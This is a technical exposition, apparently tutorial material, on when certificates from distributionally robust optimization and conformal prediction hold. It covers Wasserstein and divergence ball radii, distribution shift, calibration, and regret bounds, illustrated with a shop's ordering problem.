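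The certificate bounds only the average cost, so 95% reliability does not mean that tomorrow's cost has a 95% chance of staying below it. The 95% is also not the probability that a particular shop's bound is correct given the demands it recorded, since calculating that would require a prior. The guarantee also assumes that the shop chose its method before seeing the data. If a shop computes certificates by three methods, each with a 5% chance of failing, and reports the lowest, that certificate may fail up to 15% of the time.

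### Containing the true distribution

The simplest proof requires a ball that contains the true distribution P with probability at least 1 − β. When the ball contains P, the bound holds for every decision at once, including the one the optimizer selects, so the optimizer's curse requires no separate correction.

For the type-1 Wasserstein ball, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a result by Fournier and Guillin on how far the data can be from the true distribution. With m uncertain quantities and a radius r of at most 1,

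Prob{distance from P to the data ≥ r} ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N r^max(m,2)),

with a slightly different formula for m = 2. Setting the right side equal to β and solving for r gives

r = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(m,2)).

When the data have m dimensions, with m greater than two, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/m) as the number of samples N grows, so halving it takes 2^m times as much data. That is 8 times as much in three dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten.

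To see where the 1,024 comes from, suppose the true distribution is uniform on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest change in any coordinate. A single observation at the centre is on average 0.455 away from the other points in the cube. We can halve this distance by cutting every side in two and putting an observation at the centre of each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smaller cubes. No arrangement of 1,000 observations gets the Wasserstein distance below 0.228, and random observations do worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a tutorial, accordingly calls the N^(−1/m) rate essentially optimal.

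Problems with many more dimensions are common. Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, study decisions whose objective depends on an uncertain symmetric matrix. Such a matrix for ten items has 55 distinct entries, so halving the radius would take 2⁵⁵ times as much data. Bomze and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, point out the problem with dimension, and add structural assumptions to get a better rate.

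The constants c₁ and c₂ are another difficulty. They depend on m and on how quickly extreme values become rare. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that E[exp(‖Z‖^a)] is finite for some a > 1, and the constants depend on a and on the value of this expectation, both of which are properties of the unknown distribution. An analyst who knows a range for the data can bound them, but otherwise has to guess.

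Some assumption about extreme values is unavoidable. Suppose that one day in 1,000 brings a shortage that costs a shop 100,000, which adds 100 to its expected daily cost. A 100-day record has a 90% chance of including no such day, and it then looks just like the record of a shop that never has such shortages. No method that uses only the records can give both shops a low certificate that is 95% reliable.

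Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using the formula in practice. The constants make the ball larger than necessary, and the formula does not depend on what the data look like. Most importantly, the certificate can hold even if the ball does not contain P.

### Covering only the cost

A certificate fails only if it is below the true expected cost of the decision the analyst makes. For a convex cost with unrestricted data values, the type-1 ball of radius r adds rL to the average cost on the data, where L is the cost's steepest slope. The certificate therefore fails only if that average is more than rL below the true expected cost.

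Suppose all data lie in a region of diameter D. The cost then varies by at most LD, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, shows that a decision fixed in advance has a probability of failure of at most exp(−2Nr²/D²). The slope L cancels out and the number of dimensions never appears. Setting this equal to β gives

r = D √(log(1/β) / (2N)).

In the ten-dimensional cube, 1,000 observations and β = 0.05 give a radius of 0.039. A ball of this size cannot contain the uniform distribution, which is at least 0.228 from its center, but the ball's certificate is still at least 95% reliable.

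This does not yet account for the optimizer's curse. If the analyst chooses among K decisions, the chance that any of their bounds fails is at most K times the chance for a single decision, so keeping it within β means replacing log(1/β) with log(K/β). With a million decisions, the radius in the example rises to 0.092, still less than half of 0.228. For infinitely many decisions, a proof can use a fine grid of them and bound the error between grid points. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) does this for type-1 and type-2 balls. For a decision with k parameters, the radius is roughly √(k/N), up to a logarithmic factor, so the dimension of the decision enters under a square root instead of in the exponent. A more delicate argument sometimes removes the dependence on dimension.

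Gao's bound has an extra error term of order 1/N, which the analyst must add to the certificate. It also requires independent data with light tails, which for type 1 means that E[exp(a‖Z‖²)] is finite for some a > 0. The cost must not change too fast with the data (for type 2, its gradient must not change too fast), and it must change smoothly with the decision.

Blanchet and coworkers had found the N^(−1/2) rate earlier, using a weaker requirement. As Gao describes it, the ball only has to contain some distribution under which the truly optimal decision is also optimal. But their result holds for a fixed dimension as N grows to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for a dataset of 200 observations.

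Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the error term for type-2 balls. They assume the data are independent and bounded, the cost function is smooth, and every decision's cost varies with the data. The radius must be at least of order N^(−1/2) and below about half a critical radius. At the critical radius, an adversary can move all the probability to the worst possible data for some decision, so the certificate for that decision is its maximum cost. The shop's cost is not smooth, because it has a kink where demand equals the order. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) proves exact guarantees without restrictive assumptions on the cost functions or on how the analyst measures distance.

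### Divergence balls as confidence intervals

Since a divergence ball around the data contains no continuous distribution, its guarantee has to come from the cost too. For a chi-squared ball of size q²/N, the certificate is

average + q × standard deviation / √N,

which is the textbook upper confidence limit for a mean. With q = 1.645 it is about 95% reliable when N is large.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong extended this idea, which statisticians call empirical likelihood, to optimized decisions and to other smooth divergences. Their results require independent data, costs with a finite variance and, in the simplest case, a unique best decision. Under these conditions, the chosen decision converges as data accumulate, and the effect of having optimized it disappears from the leading term. Lam applied the idea to constraints on expected values and showed that such balls can match the accuracy of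 the central limit theorem even when they have no chance of containing the true distribution. To cover all decisions at once, Lam set the ball's size using the largest random error among them.

If demand has 101 possible values, a chi-squared ball needs a size of about 124/N to contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. A size of 2.7/N is enough to bound the expected cost of one order, and it makes the margin almost seven times smaller.

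The shop's ball of size 0.5 with five observations corresponds to q = 1.58, or about 94% reliability. But five days are too few for this approximation. Even if the costs were normally distributed, uncertainty about their variance would reduce the reliability to about 88%, and that figure doesn't yet account for choosing the order.

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn looked for the lowest certificate whose probability of failure falls at least as fast as exp(−rN), among all methods that use the data only through the observed frequencies p̂_i. The answer is DRO over all distributions with Σ p̂_i log(p̂_i/p_i) ≤ r. This is the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, so the ball can include demands the shop has never seen. Their basic result assumes independent data with finitely many possible values. It is a strong argument for DRO, but r stays fixed as N grows, so the certificate never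 converges to the true optimal cost. The result does not address how to get 95% reliability at every sample size.

| Result | Size of the ball | Assumptions besides independent data | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | N^(−1/m) for m > 2 | Light tails, with known constants | Holds for any N |
| Blanchet and coworkers | N^(−1/2) | Fixed dimension | Only as N grows to infinity |
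| Gao | About N^(−1/2) | Light tails, limited slopes or gradients | Any N, with an error of order 1/N |
| Azizian and colleagues | From N^(−1/2) up to about half the critical radius | Bounded data, smooth costs | Any N that leaves room for such a radius, with no error term |
| Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong; Lam | Divergence of order 1/N | Finite variance and regularity conditions | Only as N grows to infinity |
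| Van Parys and coworkers | Fixed divergence r | Finitely many values in the basic case | Failure falls like exp(−rN) |

### Radii chosen by cross-validation

A guarantee with a good rate can still give a radius too large to use. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, prove an N^(−1/2) guarantee with every constant written out. Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of an outcome from a list of features, and its loss has the same shape as the shop's cost. The proof requires only slightly more than a finite variance. But with 30 features, the constant is more than 2,000, so the radius for 10,000 observations is above 20. In their experiment with 30 features, they searched only radii up to 2. The formula gives a radius that small only with more than a million observations.

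Analysts therefore usually choose the radius by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts. For each candidate radius, they compute a decision from four parts and measure its loss on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then keep the radius with the lowest average loss.

Zhang and colleagues compared the cross-validated radius with two others that can be found only in a simulation, where the true distribution is known. The first is the radius with the lowest cost on 10,000 new cases, and the second is the smallest radius whose certificate held in at least 95% of 100 trials. As the sample size N grew from 10 to 10,000, all three radii shrank roughly like N^(−1/2). This supports the theory's rate, but it does not show that the cross-validated radius is large enough, because a radius half the size needed would shrink at the same rate.

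Cross-validation can void the guarantee because it selects a radius for low cost, whether or not the resulting bound is reliable. In the extreme case of the shop with unlimited demand, every type-1 radius leads to the same order, so cross-validation can't distinguish between them. If the shop picks a radius of zero, it certifies the average cost on its own data, which tends to be too low because of the optimizer's curse.

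There are two simple repairs. The analyst can set a minimum radius from one of the theorems and let cross-validation choose anything above it. If the bound holds for all decisions at the minimum radius, it also holds at any larger one, but the minimum must be small enough to be useful. Alternatively, the analyst can hold out some data, choose the decision, and then use the held-out data to bound its cost. For costs between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality with 1,000 held-out cases gives a margin of 3.9 at 95% reliability. This bound needs no ball, but the held-out cases cannot be used to choose the decision.

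Other ways of setting the size have other aims. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024) takes a weighted average of the cost on the data and the worst-case cost, and shows that some weight makes the optimal value an unbiased estimate of the true optimal value. Such an estimate can easily be too low half the time, so it would make a poor certificate.

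### Learned centres and radii

The containment argument works for any ball, so the ball does not have to be centred on the data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) fits a model to the data and centres the ball on the distribution that model predicts. A second model predicts the radius from features of the problem, such as the sample size. A calibration step then corrects this radius using the second model's errors on other problems.

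Guo tested the method on newsvendor problems with the same unit costs as the shop. The 25,000 test problems covered five kinds of demand distribution and had between 20 and 500 observations. The target was for the set to contain the true distribution 95% of the time. Regret is how much more the order costs on average than the best possible order.

| Centre and radius | True distribution in the ball | Mean radius | Mean regret |
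|---|---|---|---|
| Data, with radius from resampling the data | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Fitted model, learned radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fitted model, learned and calibrated radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fitted model, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The learned radius met the target, but calibration made almost no difference and the orders were worse than those based on the data. The three radii around the fitted model lead to the same orders and so the same regret, but the learned radii add about 40 to the certificate, compared with 106 for the fixed one. The 95.5% is an average over all the problems, and the figure ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size.

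In a second experiment, Guo simulated 4,000 portfolio problems with five assets and 25 observations. The ball around the data whose radius was set by resampling never contained the true distribution, but its certificate held every time, so a certificate may need little containment. The certificates from the other three methods also held every time. Guo could only approximate the distances used to check containment, with an average error of 25% in the ten cases that allowed an exact comparison. Errors of that size probably do not explain the result, because the calibrated ball was almost five times as large as the one from resampling and contained the true distribution about 95% of the time. Raising containment from zero to 95% had no detectable effect on regret in this experiment.

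The calibration step also needs at least 19 earlier problems for 95% reliability. In a test on real portfolios, Guo had only 12, so the corrected radius was infinite, which is valid but useless as a certificate.

### Shift, dependence and corrupted data

All these guarantees assume that the observations come from the distribution that will hold when the decision takes effect. If the distribution changes after the analyst collects the data, the certificate can fail no matter how large N is.

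For Wasserstein balls, a larger radius can account for a limited shift in the distribution. Suppose a ball of radius 3 contains the old distribution of demand, and the new distribution is at most 5 away from the old one. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius 8 with the same center contains the new distribution. For the shop, the extra 5 adds 20 to the certificate. Four times as much data might halve the original radius of 3, but it would not reduce the 5 added for the shift.

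Azizian and colleagues prove a similar result for balls that cover only the cost. If ρ_N is the smallest radius the sample size allows and the analyst uses a larger radius ρ, the certificate also holds for every distribution whose squared distance from the old one is at most ρ(ρ − ρ_N). With ρ_N = 1 and ρ = 5, the distribution can shift by up to about 4.5.

The analyst still has to say how large the shift could be. In low dimensions, past changes, such as the difference between last winter and this one, are a reasonable guide. In high dimensions, two samples from the same distribution can be far apart, so the distance between two winters would greatly overstate the change. Comparing the average cost of the same decision in both winters avoids this problem. Divergence balls are harder to adapt to a shift because they exclude demands the shop has never seen, and a ball with size of order 1/N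 leaves less room for any shift as N grows.

Guo's experiments show what happens when nobody allows for a shift. In one, a model predicted the distribution from observed features. With features like those in the training data, the calibrated ball contained the true distribution 94.7% of the time. With higher feature values than any in training, this fell to 76.2%, and when the model had the wrong form it fell to 19.4%. A ball around the data that ignored the features did better in the last two cases, at 95.5% and 68.9%. (These figures also rely on approximate distances.)

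Updating the radius over time can help. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, a set whose radius was enlarged after each failure contained the true distribution 94.9% of the time and took 123 observations to recover. A set with a radius fixed at the start contained it 59.3% of the time and never recovered. But the 94.9% is an average over the whole sequence, and a decision made just after the change would have had much less protection.

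Dependence between observations reduces the information in the data. Suppose daily costs have a correlation of 0.8 one day apart, 0.64 two days apart, and so on. The variance of a long-run average is then nine times as large as for independent days. A record of 900 days therefore gives about as much information about the average as 100 independent days, and a radius of order N^(−1/2) must be three times as large. Analysts can often estimate this effect by resampling blocks of consecutive days instead of single days. They cannot correct for dependence if all the data share one cause, such as a single recession, because more days from the same recession do not show what happens outside it.

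A certificate for the long-run expected cost may not bound tomorrow's expected cost. If busy days usually follow busy days, tomorrow's expected cost after a record-breaking day can be much higher. A shop that orders every morning needs a distribution for the next day's demand given recent demand, and far fewer past days are relevant to estimating it.

A larger radius can account for corrupted records if the analyst can bound their number and the size of their errors. Suppose at most 1% of the recorded demands are wrong, and all demands, both true and recorded, lie between 0 and 200. Correcting the records would move at most 1% of the probability by at most 200, so adding 2 to the radius is enough, which adds 8 to the shop's certificate. Without a bound on the values, a single bad record can move the centre of the ball any distance.

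This repair adds a lot to the radius and the certificate if errors are common. Many shops record sales instead of demand, so on days when they run out, they record only the amount they had in stock. If this happens on 20% of days, the same calculation adds 40 to the radius and 160 to the certificate. The shop would do better to count the customers it turns away.

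## Building the set from a machine-learning prediction

A shop that orders every morning can often predict the day's demand from the weather, the weekday and recent sales. If today's forecast is 100 units, the shop needs to know how wrong that forecast could be. The spread of demand over the whole year is a poor measure of this. The usual approach is to build an uncertainty set around the forecast and choose the order with the lowest worst-case cost in that set. The set moves with the forecast, so each day has its own order and its own certificate.

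This certificate bounds the cost on a single day with a stated probability, whereas certificates from ambiguity sets bound the average cost over many days.

### Split conformal prediction

Machine-learning models rarely come with a proven limit on their errors. Split conformal prediction instead measures a model's errors on cases left out of its training. The shop would use it as follows.

1. Train the model on some past days and hold back 99 others, the calibration cases.
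2. Choose a score that measures how badly a forecast missed, such as the absolute difference between demand and forecast, and compute it for each calibration case.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 12.
4. On a new day, include every demand whose score would be at most 12. For a forecast of 100, the set runs from 88 to 112.

This set contains the true demand with probability at least 90%. The proof assumes that the 99 calibration days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of what we observe. The new day's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores.

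*Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2023) gives the rank as (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for n calibration cases and a permitted failure rate α. A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least nine cases, since with eight the rank is nine and there is no ninth score. The shop can use any model, however crude or complicated, because a poor one only makes the set wider. But the shop must choose the score without looking at the calibration cases. Other versions of conformal prediction don't require holding cases back, but they need more computation.

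With the same unit costs as before (4 for unmet demand and 1 for unsold stock), the best order for demands from 88 to 112 is 107.2, which costs 19.2 at either end of the range. The shop can therefore certify a cost of at most 19.2 with 90% probability. The certificate does not limit the cost when demand falls outside the range. If demand reaches 150, for example, the order costs 171.

### From covered outcomes to certified costs

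If the outcome is in the set, the cost cannot exceed the worst cost in the set, so the certificate holds at least as often as the set covers the outcome. Patel and colleagues also bound how pessimistic the certificate can be. If the cost changes by at most L per unit of error, then with the same probability the certificate exceeds the best cost achievable with hindsight by at most L times the width of the set.

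A decision's loss can stay within its certified limit even when the outcome is outside the set. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Robustness Control*, give an example with two assets and a circular set of possible returns. A circle that covers the returns 90% of the time gives a certified loss of 1.93, which holds 98% of the time. A smaller circle covers the returns only 56% of the time, but its certified loss of 1.25 still holds 90% of the time.

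Gorissen and colleagues described this effect for a ball around ten errors. The portfolio's loss depends on a single weighted sum of the returns, so most returns outside the larger circle still give a loss within that circle's certificate. If the errors are independent and normal, the loss exceeds the certificate only 1.6% of the time.

This waste is consistent with the result of Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025). *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* proves that building a set with 90% coverage and then guarding against its worst case can still give the best possible decision and certificate, but it allows sets of any shape. The set can contain every outcome for which the best decision meets its certificate, and it then covers the outcome exactly as often as the certificate holds. In the example with two assets, this set is everything on one side of a straight line.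 The waste comes from requiring a circle, and it grows with the number of uncertain quantities. For the shop there is no waste, because every demand outside 88 to 112 costs more than 19.2.

Hu and colleagues keep simple shapes but drop the coverage requirement. Their method adjusts the set to minimize the average certificate, while requiring the certificate to hold in 90% of the training cases. They tested it on portfolios of 15 US stocks. With conformal ellipsoids, the average certified daily loss was 6.3%, and the certificate held 99.9% of the time. With their method, the certified loss was 1.0%, and the certificate held 90.8% of the time. The portfolios' average daily returns differed much less, at 0.069% and 0.077%. Most of the improvement was in the certificate, which matters to an investor who has to set aside capital to cover the certified loss.

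A set tuned to hold in 90% of the training cases may hold less often on new ones, so Hu and colleagues give a second version that restores the 90% guarantee by recalibrating the set's size on separate cases. A simpler fix is to apply the conformal steps to the costs. The analyst chooses in advance a rule that turns each forecast into a decision and a provisional certificate. The score is the actual cost minus the provisional certificate, and the analyst adds the 90th smallest of 99 such scores to each new provisional certificate. The proof is the same as before.

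### Sets for complicated predictions

The shape matters even more when the model predicts thousands of quantities at once. Patel and colleagues study traffic in Manhattan, using a network of 4,584 junctions and 9,867 road segments. A generative model uses radar images to produce random examples of possible rainfall maps, which determine the travel cost on each segment. The score is the distance from the true costs to the nearest of several generated examples, so the set is a collection of balls, one around each example. The computer can easily find the worst case by checking the balls one at a time.

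| Set | Uses the weather forecast | Coverage in 128 tests | Average certified travel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | No | 94% | 7,863 |
| Ellipsoid | No | 94% | 7,039 |
| Box | Yes | 93% | 34,559 |
| Ellipsoid | Yes | 92% | 8,808 |
| Collection of balls | Yes | 94% | 4,171 |

The sets have similar coverage, but the certified costs differ by a factor of eight. A box or an ellipsoid built around the forecast does worse than one that ignores the weather. The costs are averages over only ten test cases, though the differences are large.

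For example, suppose a storm will hit one of two roads, so that their travel costs are either 10 and 30 or 30 and 10. Splitting the traffic evenly gives an average cost of 20 in both cases. A box that contains both cases also contains the case where both roads cost 30, so the certified worst-case cost of the even split is 30. If the set is instead two small balls, one around each real case, the certified cost is little more than 20.

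In *A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Robust Optimization*, Boucher builds the uncertainty set from the loss function used to train the prediction model. In synthetic experiments, this method needed radii up to ten times smaller than other approaches did.

### When to guard against the worst case in the set

A prediction model can also supply probabilities, and a decision maker who wants the best average result should use them. Kiyani and colleagues instead consider someone who wants the best result they can count on with, say, 90% probability, which is called the value at risk. They prove that if this person knows only that the prediction set contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, choosing the action whose worst result over the set is best gives the best guarantee.

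One test of the rule used chest X-rays from patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung opacity. Each action has a utility from 0 to 10 for each condition. For a healthy patient, no action is worth 10 and further testing is worth 4. For a patient with COVID-19, no action is worth 0 and testing is worth 8. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of being healthy and a 40% chance of having COVID-19. No action has an average utility of 6, compared with 5.6 for testing, so someone who maximizes the average chooses no action. If the prediction set contains both conditions, the worst-case rule chooses testing, because testing is worth at least 4 under either condition, while no action could be worth 0.

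In the experiment, maximizing average utility led to no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With 98% coverage, the worst-case rule reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, the rule with 95% coverage recommended 75% fewer films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15%. The medical result depends heavily on the utility table. If sending home a patient with COVID-19 had a utility of −20 instead of 0, maximizing the average would also favour testing in the example above.

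### What 90% on average can hide

The conformal guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose a shop uses the same threshold for 1,000 days, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are holidays, when demand is harder to predict. If its sets contain the true demand on 900 of the 1,000 days, they could cover 850 of the ordinary days (94%) and only 50 of the holidays. The shop's 90% certificate would then fail on half the holidays.

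If the shop knows which days are holidays, it can calibrate them separately. With 20 past holidays, the threshold is the 19th smallest of their scores. This gives 90% coverage for holidays, but the set may be much wider, and the threshold depends heavily on one or two unusual days.

*Conditional Robust Optimization for Data-driven Decision-Making* (Chenreddy, 2025) describes a method that Chenreddy developed with Nymisha Bandi and Erick Delage to find the groups automatically. Neural networks sort trading days into clusters by trading volume and market indices, and build a separate set of possible stock returns for each cluster. If each set contains the actual returns on at least 90% of the days in its cluster, overall coverage is at least 90%. The sets are sized using the networks' training days, so this coverage is not guaranteed for new days. Chenreddy suggests a resampling method that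 gives an approximate guarantee when there is enough data.

The tests used random selections of 15 US stocks. In 2019 the value at risk at the 99% level was 2.02% with the clusters and 2.35% with the better of two methods that ignored the market data. In 2017 the smaller cluster contained a fifth of the days, and its value at risk was 1.43%, compared with 1.13% for an ordinary ellipsoid. Chenreddy attributes the higher risk to the lack of data for that cluster.

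It would be better still to have 90% coverage for every combination of features, but without further assumptions, a method can guarantee this from finite data only by making its sets too large to be useful. Suppose demand behaves quite differently when the temperature is between 21.36 and 21.38 degrees. If no calibration day falls in that range, the data look the same as if nothing unusual happened there. A method that must work in both situations has to allow for almost any demand at 21.37 degrees. The shop can assume that demand changes smoothly with temperature, or settle for guarantees on a list of groups, but the list may leave out the group that matters. For example, a doctor may care most about patients for whom the system recommends no action, and Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each recommended action to future work.

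### An unlucky set of calibration cases

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. With 99 cases and the 90th smallest score, the true coverage is below 90% for about 46% of possible calibration sets, though usually by only a few percentage points. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%, the shop should use the 95th smallest score instead.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare several ways of getting this stronger guarantee. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution needs at least 29 calibration cases for 90% coverage and 299 for 99%. A simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality needs at least 170 and 15,178, respectively. With fewer cases, these methods return an infinite threshold.

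A Wasserstein ball around the scores always gives a finite threshold because it adds a fixed distance to the 90th percentile of the observed scores, whereas conformal prediction moves to a higher-ranked score. To prove that this distance is large enough, Long and colleagues need a lower limit on the probability density of the scores throughout their range. Analysts seldom know this limit, and even when they do, the threshold can be useless. For a single score that is uniform between 0 and 1, the added distance is 1.36, which is larger than the whole range of possible scores.

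In simulations with 1,000 scores, the Hoeffding formula overshot the true 90th percentile by 4% to 22%, depending on the distribution, with the largest overshoot for exponentially distributed scores. Wasserstein thresholds, with distances tuned by simulation, overshot by 3% to 10%, but tuning requires knowing the true distribution. For exponential scores, the exact binomial method would use the 916th smallest score and overshoot by about 7%, slightly less than the tuned Wasserstein threshold. An analyst with enough independent cases therefore has little reason to prefer the Wasserstein threshold, unless the distribution may change later.

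### Choosing the coverage level

The shop still needs a reason to choose 90% coverage over 80% or 99%. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, start from a set of a given size and estimate how often it misses the outcome and how much regret its decisions cause. Regret is the cost of the decision minus the lowest cost possible with hindsight. They include the next case in both estimates and assume it will be as bad as possible. If 9 of 99 calibration outcomes fall outside the set, the estimated failure rate is (9 + 1)/100 = 10%. If regret averages 5 over the 99 cases and cannot exceed 200, the estimated regret is (99 × 5 + 200)/100 = 6.95.

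These estimates are high enough on average, but any single one can be too low. Zhou and Zhu also give a correction that makes an estimate high enough with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95%, it raises the estimated failure rate in this example from 10% to about 27%. The method also needs a known limit on regret. In some of their experiments, Zhou and Zhu used the largest regret observed so far, which does not support a guarantee.

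The method was tested on a linear program and on newsvendor, portfolio and shortest-path problems. Three common ways of aiming for a 5% failure rate all led to higher regret than choosing a level from the estimated trade-off.

More protection can reduce regret. Suppose the shop's forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 7.3, so a range of ±12 covers 90% of days. With no protection, the shop orders the forecast of 100, at an average cost of 14.6. With the ±12 range, it orders 107.2 and the average falls to 10.3, close to the lowest possible average of 10.2. With a range of ±24, which covers 99.9% of days, it orders 114.4 and the average rises to 14.7. Some protection helps here because running short costs more than having stock left over.

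If a manager picks a level after looking at these estimates, the choice depends on the calibration cases, so those cases are no longer exchangeable with the next one. Zhou and Zhu solve this by splitting the calibration cases in two. The manager uses one half to choose a level, and the method estimates the failure rate and regret from the other half. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) goes further and calibrates regret directly instead of prediction errors.

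### When the cases are not exchangeable

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, but it requires the new case to come from the same process as the calibration cases. A recommendation can violate this requirement by changing what people do. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a side street takes 20 minutes, give or take 5, based on days when few drivers used it. If the app sends thousands of drivers down that street, the trip could take 40 minutes. More data from before the app's launch would only make the company more confident in the wrong range. In the Manhattan study, travel costs depend on rainfall and speed limits but not on where the method sends traffic, so the tests could not reveal this problem.

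The app's developers could collect calibration cases while drivers follow its recommendations. These cases would be valid for that recommendation policy and roughly that number of users, so the developers would need new ones after a major change to either. Patel and colleagues note that when each decision affects the next case, conformal methods must work without assuming exchangeability.

Updating the model causes a different problem, because the scores measure the old model's errors. A new model may be more accurate on average and still make larger errors on some days, so the shop has to recompute the scores, using calibration days that the new model was not trained on. A model that had memorized the calibration days would have zero error on them, so the threshold would be zero. Comparing 20 candidate models on the same calibration days and keeping the one with the smallest threshold also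 breaks the guarantee. The smallest threshold is likely to be too small by chance, just as the lowest estimated cost is in the optimizer's curse.

If the change is limited, the shop can allow for it. Long and colleagues show that if the change can move each score by at most a fixed amount, adding that amount to the threshold preserves the guarantee. An allowance of 3 units would widen the shop's range from ±12 to ±15 and raise its certificate from 19.2 to 24. If up to 5% of cases could change in any way, the shop could aim for 95% coverage on the old cases, which leaves at least 90% on the new ones. These limits apply to changes in the forecast errors, not in demand, so a large rise in demand does not weaken the guarantee if the model predicts it. But the shop cannot use the old calibration cases to decide how large the allowance should be, because they all come from before the change.

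## Judging how far the decision is from the best one

A certificate puts an upper bound on a decision's cost, but another decision might have cost much less. Suppose a company must choose between two plans, and its uncertainty set contains three scenarios.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Plan B | 4 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
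| Lowest possible cost | 4 | 9 | 12 | | |

The worst-case rule picks plan A because A never costs more than 12, while plan B can cost 13. But in scenario 1, A costs 10 when the company could have paid 4, a regret of 6, whereas B's regret is at most 1. The certificate for A is correct, but someone who reads only the certificate won't learn about A's regret of 6.

How much the two rules differ depends on what the analyst counts as a cost. When the shop's forecast range ran from 88 to 112 units, it counted only unsold stock and unmet demand, ordered 107.2 and certified a cost of at most 19.2. A shop that knew the demand would pay nothing by this measure, so cost and regret were the same. Now suppose the shop buys each unit for 1, sells it for 5 and wants the highest guaranteed profit. Profit is always lowest when demand is 88, so the worst-case rule orders 88 and guarantees 352. If demand turns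 out to be 112, the shop misses 24 sales and earns 96 less than it could have. The regret rule still orders 107.2, which guarantees only 332.8 but keeps profit within 19.2 of the best possible at any demand in the range.

### A simple regret certificate

Let C be the certified worst-case cost of a decision, and let L be a lower bound on the cost of every decision in every scenario in the set. In every scenario the decision costs at most C and the best decision costs at least L, so the regret is at most C − L. For plan A this bound is 12 − 4 = 8. The true maximum regret is 6, which is lower than the bound because the 12 and the 4 come from different scenarios.

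L has to be a proven lower bound on the cost over every combination of decision and data, not just the lowest cost that a search has found. A loose bound gives a larger but still valid certificate.

The certificate C − L can be far larger than the true regret when all costs rise and fall together. Suppose every plan's cost is proportional to the price of fuel, which may double, and the best plan costs between 50 and 100. That plan has no regret at any price, but C − L is 50. If costs cannot be negative and some scenario allows a cost of zero, C − L equals C. Subtracting L also doesn't help anyone choose between plans, since L is the same for all of them. Plan B's true regret is only 1, but its certificate is 9, which is worse than Plan A's 8.

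The analyst can tighten the limit on regret by dividing the set into parts and computing C − L for each part. The largest difference limits the regret over the whole set. Ten equal price bands reduce the fuel certificate from 50 to 5, and treating the three scenarios as separate parts gives exactly 6 for plan A and 1 for plan B.

For many routing and selection problems, there is an exact method. Suppose two routes share a bridge that takes 10 to 20 minutes. Route 1 continues on a highway that takes 20 to 30 minutes, and route 2 on a back road that takes 15 to 40. Route 1 takes at most 50 minutes, and no route can take less than 25, so the simple certificate for route 1 is 25. To find the exact value, set every road on route 1 to its longest time and every other road to its shortest. Route 1 then takes 50 minutes and route 2 takes 35, so the highest regret is 15. No scenario can do more damage,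 because the regret only grows when the chosen roads get slower or the others get faster. (The bridge adds the same time to both routes.)

*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) calls this the canonical cost scenario. A checker needs only a proof that no route takes less than 35 minutes in that scenario. *A linear programming based heuristic framework for min-max regret combinatorial optimization problems* (2016) notes that if the ordinary problem is NP-hard, so is finding the exact regret of a plan. But any proven lower bound on the best cost in that scenario gives a valid certificate.

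### Minimax regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage responded to the apparent pessimism of Wald's worst-case rule by proposing to choose the decision whose highest regret is lowest. If that decision's highest regret is R and the true data lie in the set, it costs at most R more than the best decision for the true data. Plan B, for example, costs at most 1 more than the best plan for that year, whether the year is good or bad.

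Finding the minimax-regret decision is often much harder than finding the robust one. If each cost lies in its own interval, the robust problem is as easy as the ordinary one, because the analyst can set every cost to its upper limit and solve once. Regret is measured against the best decision for each scenario, so the benchmark changes with the scenario and is itself the solution of an optimization problem. Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026), in *Linear Objective Problems*, report that finding a shortest path or a minimum spanning tree, normally easy, becomes NP-hard under minimax regret with interval costs, although minimum cut stays easy.

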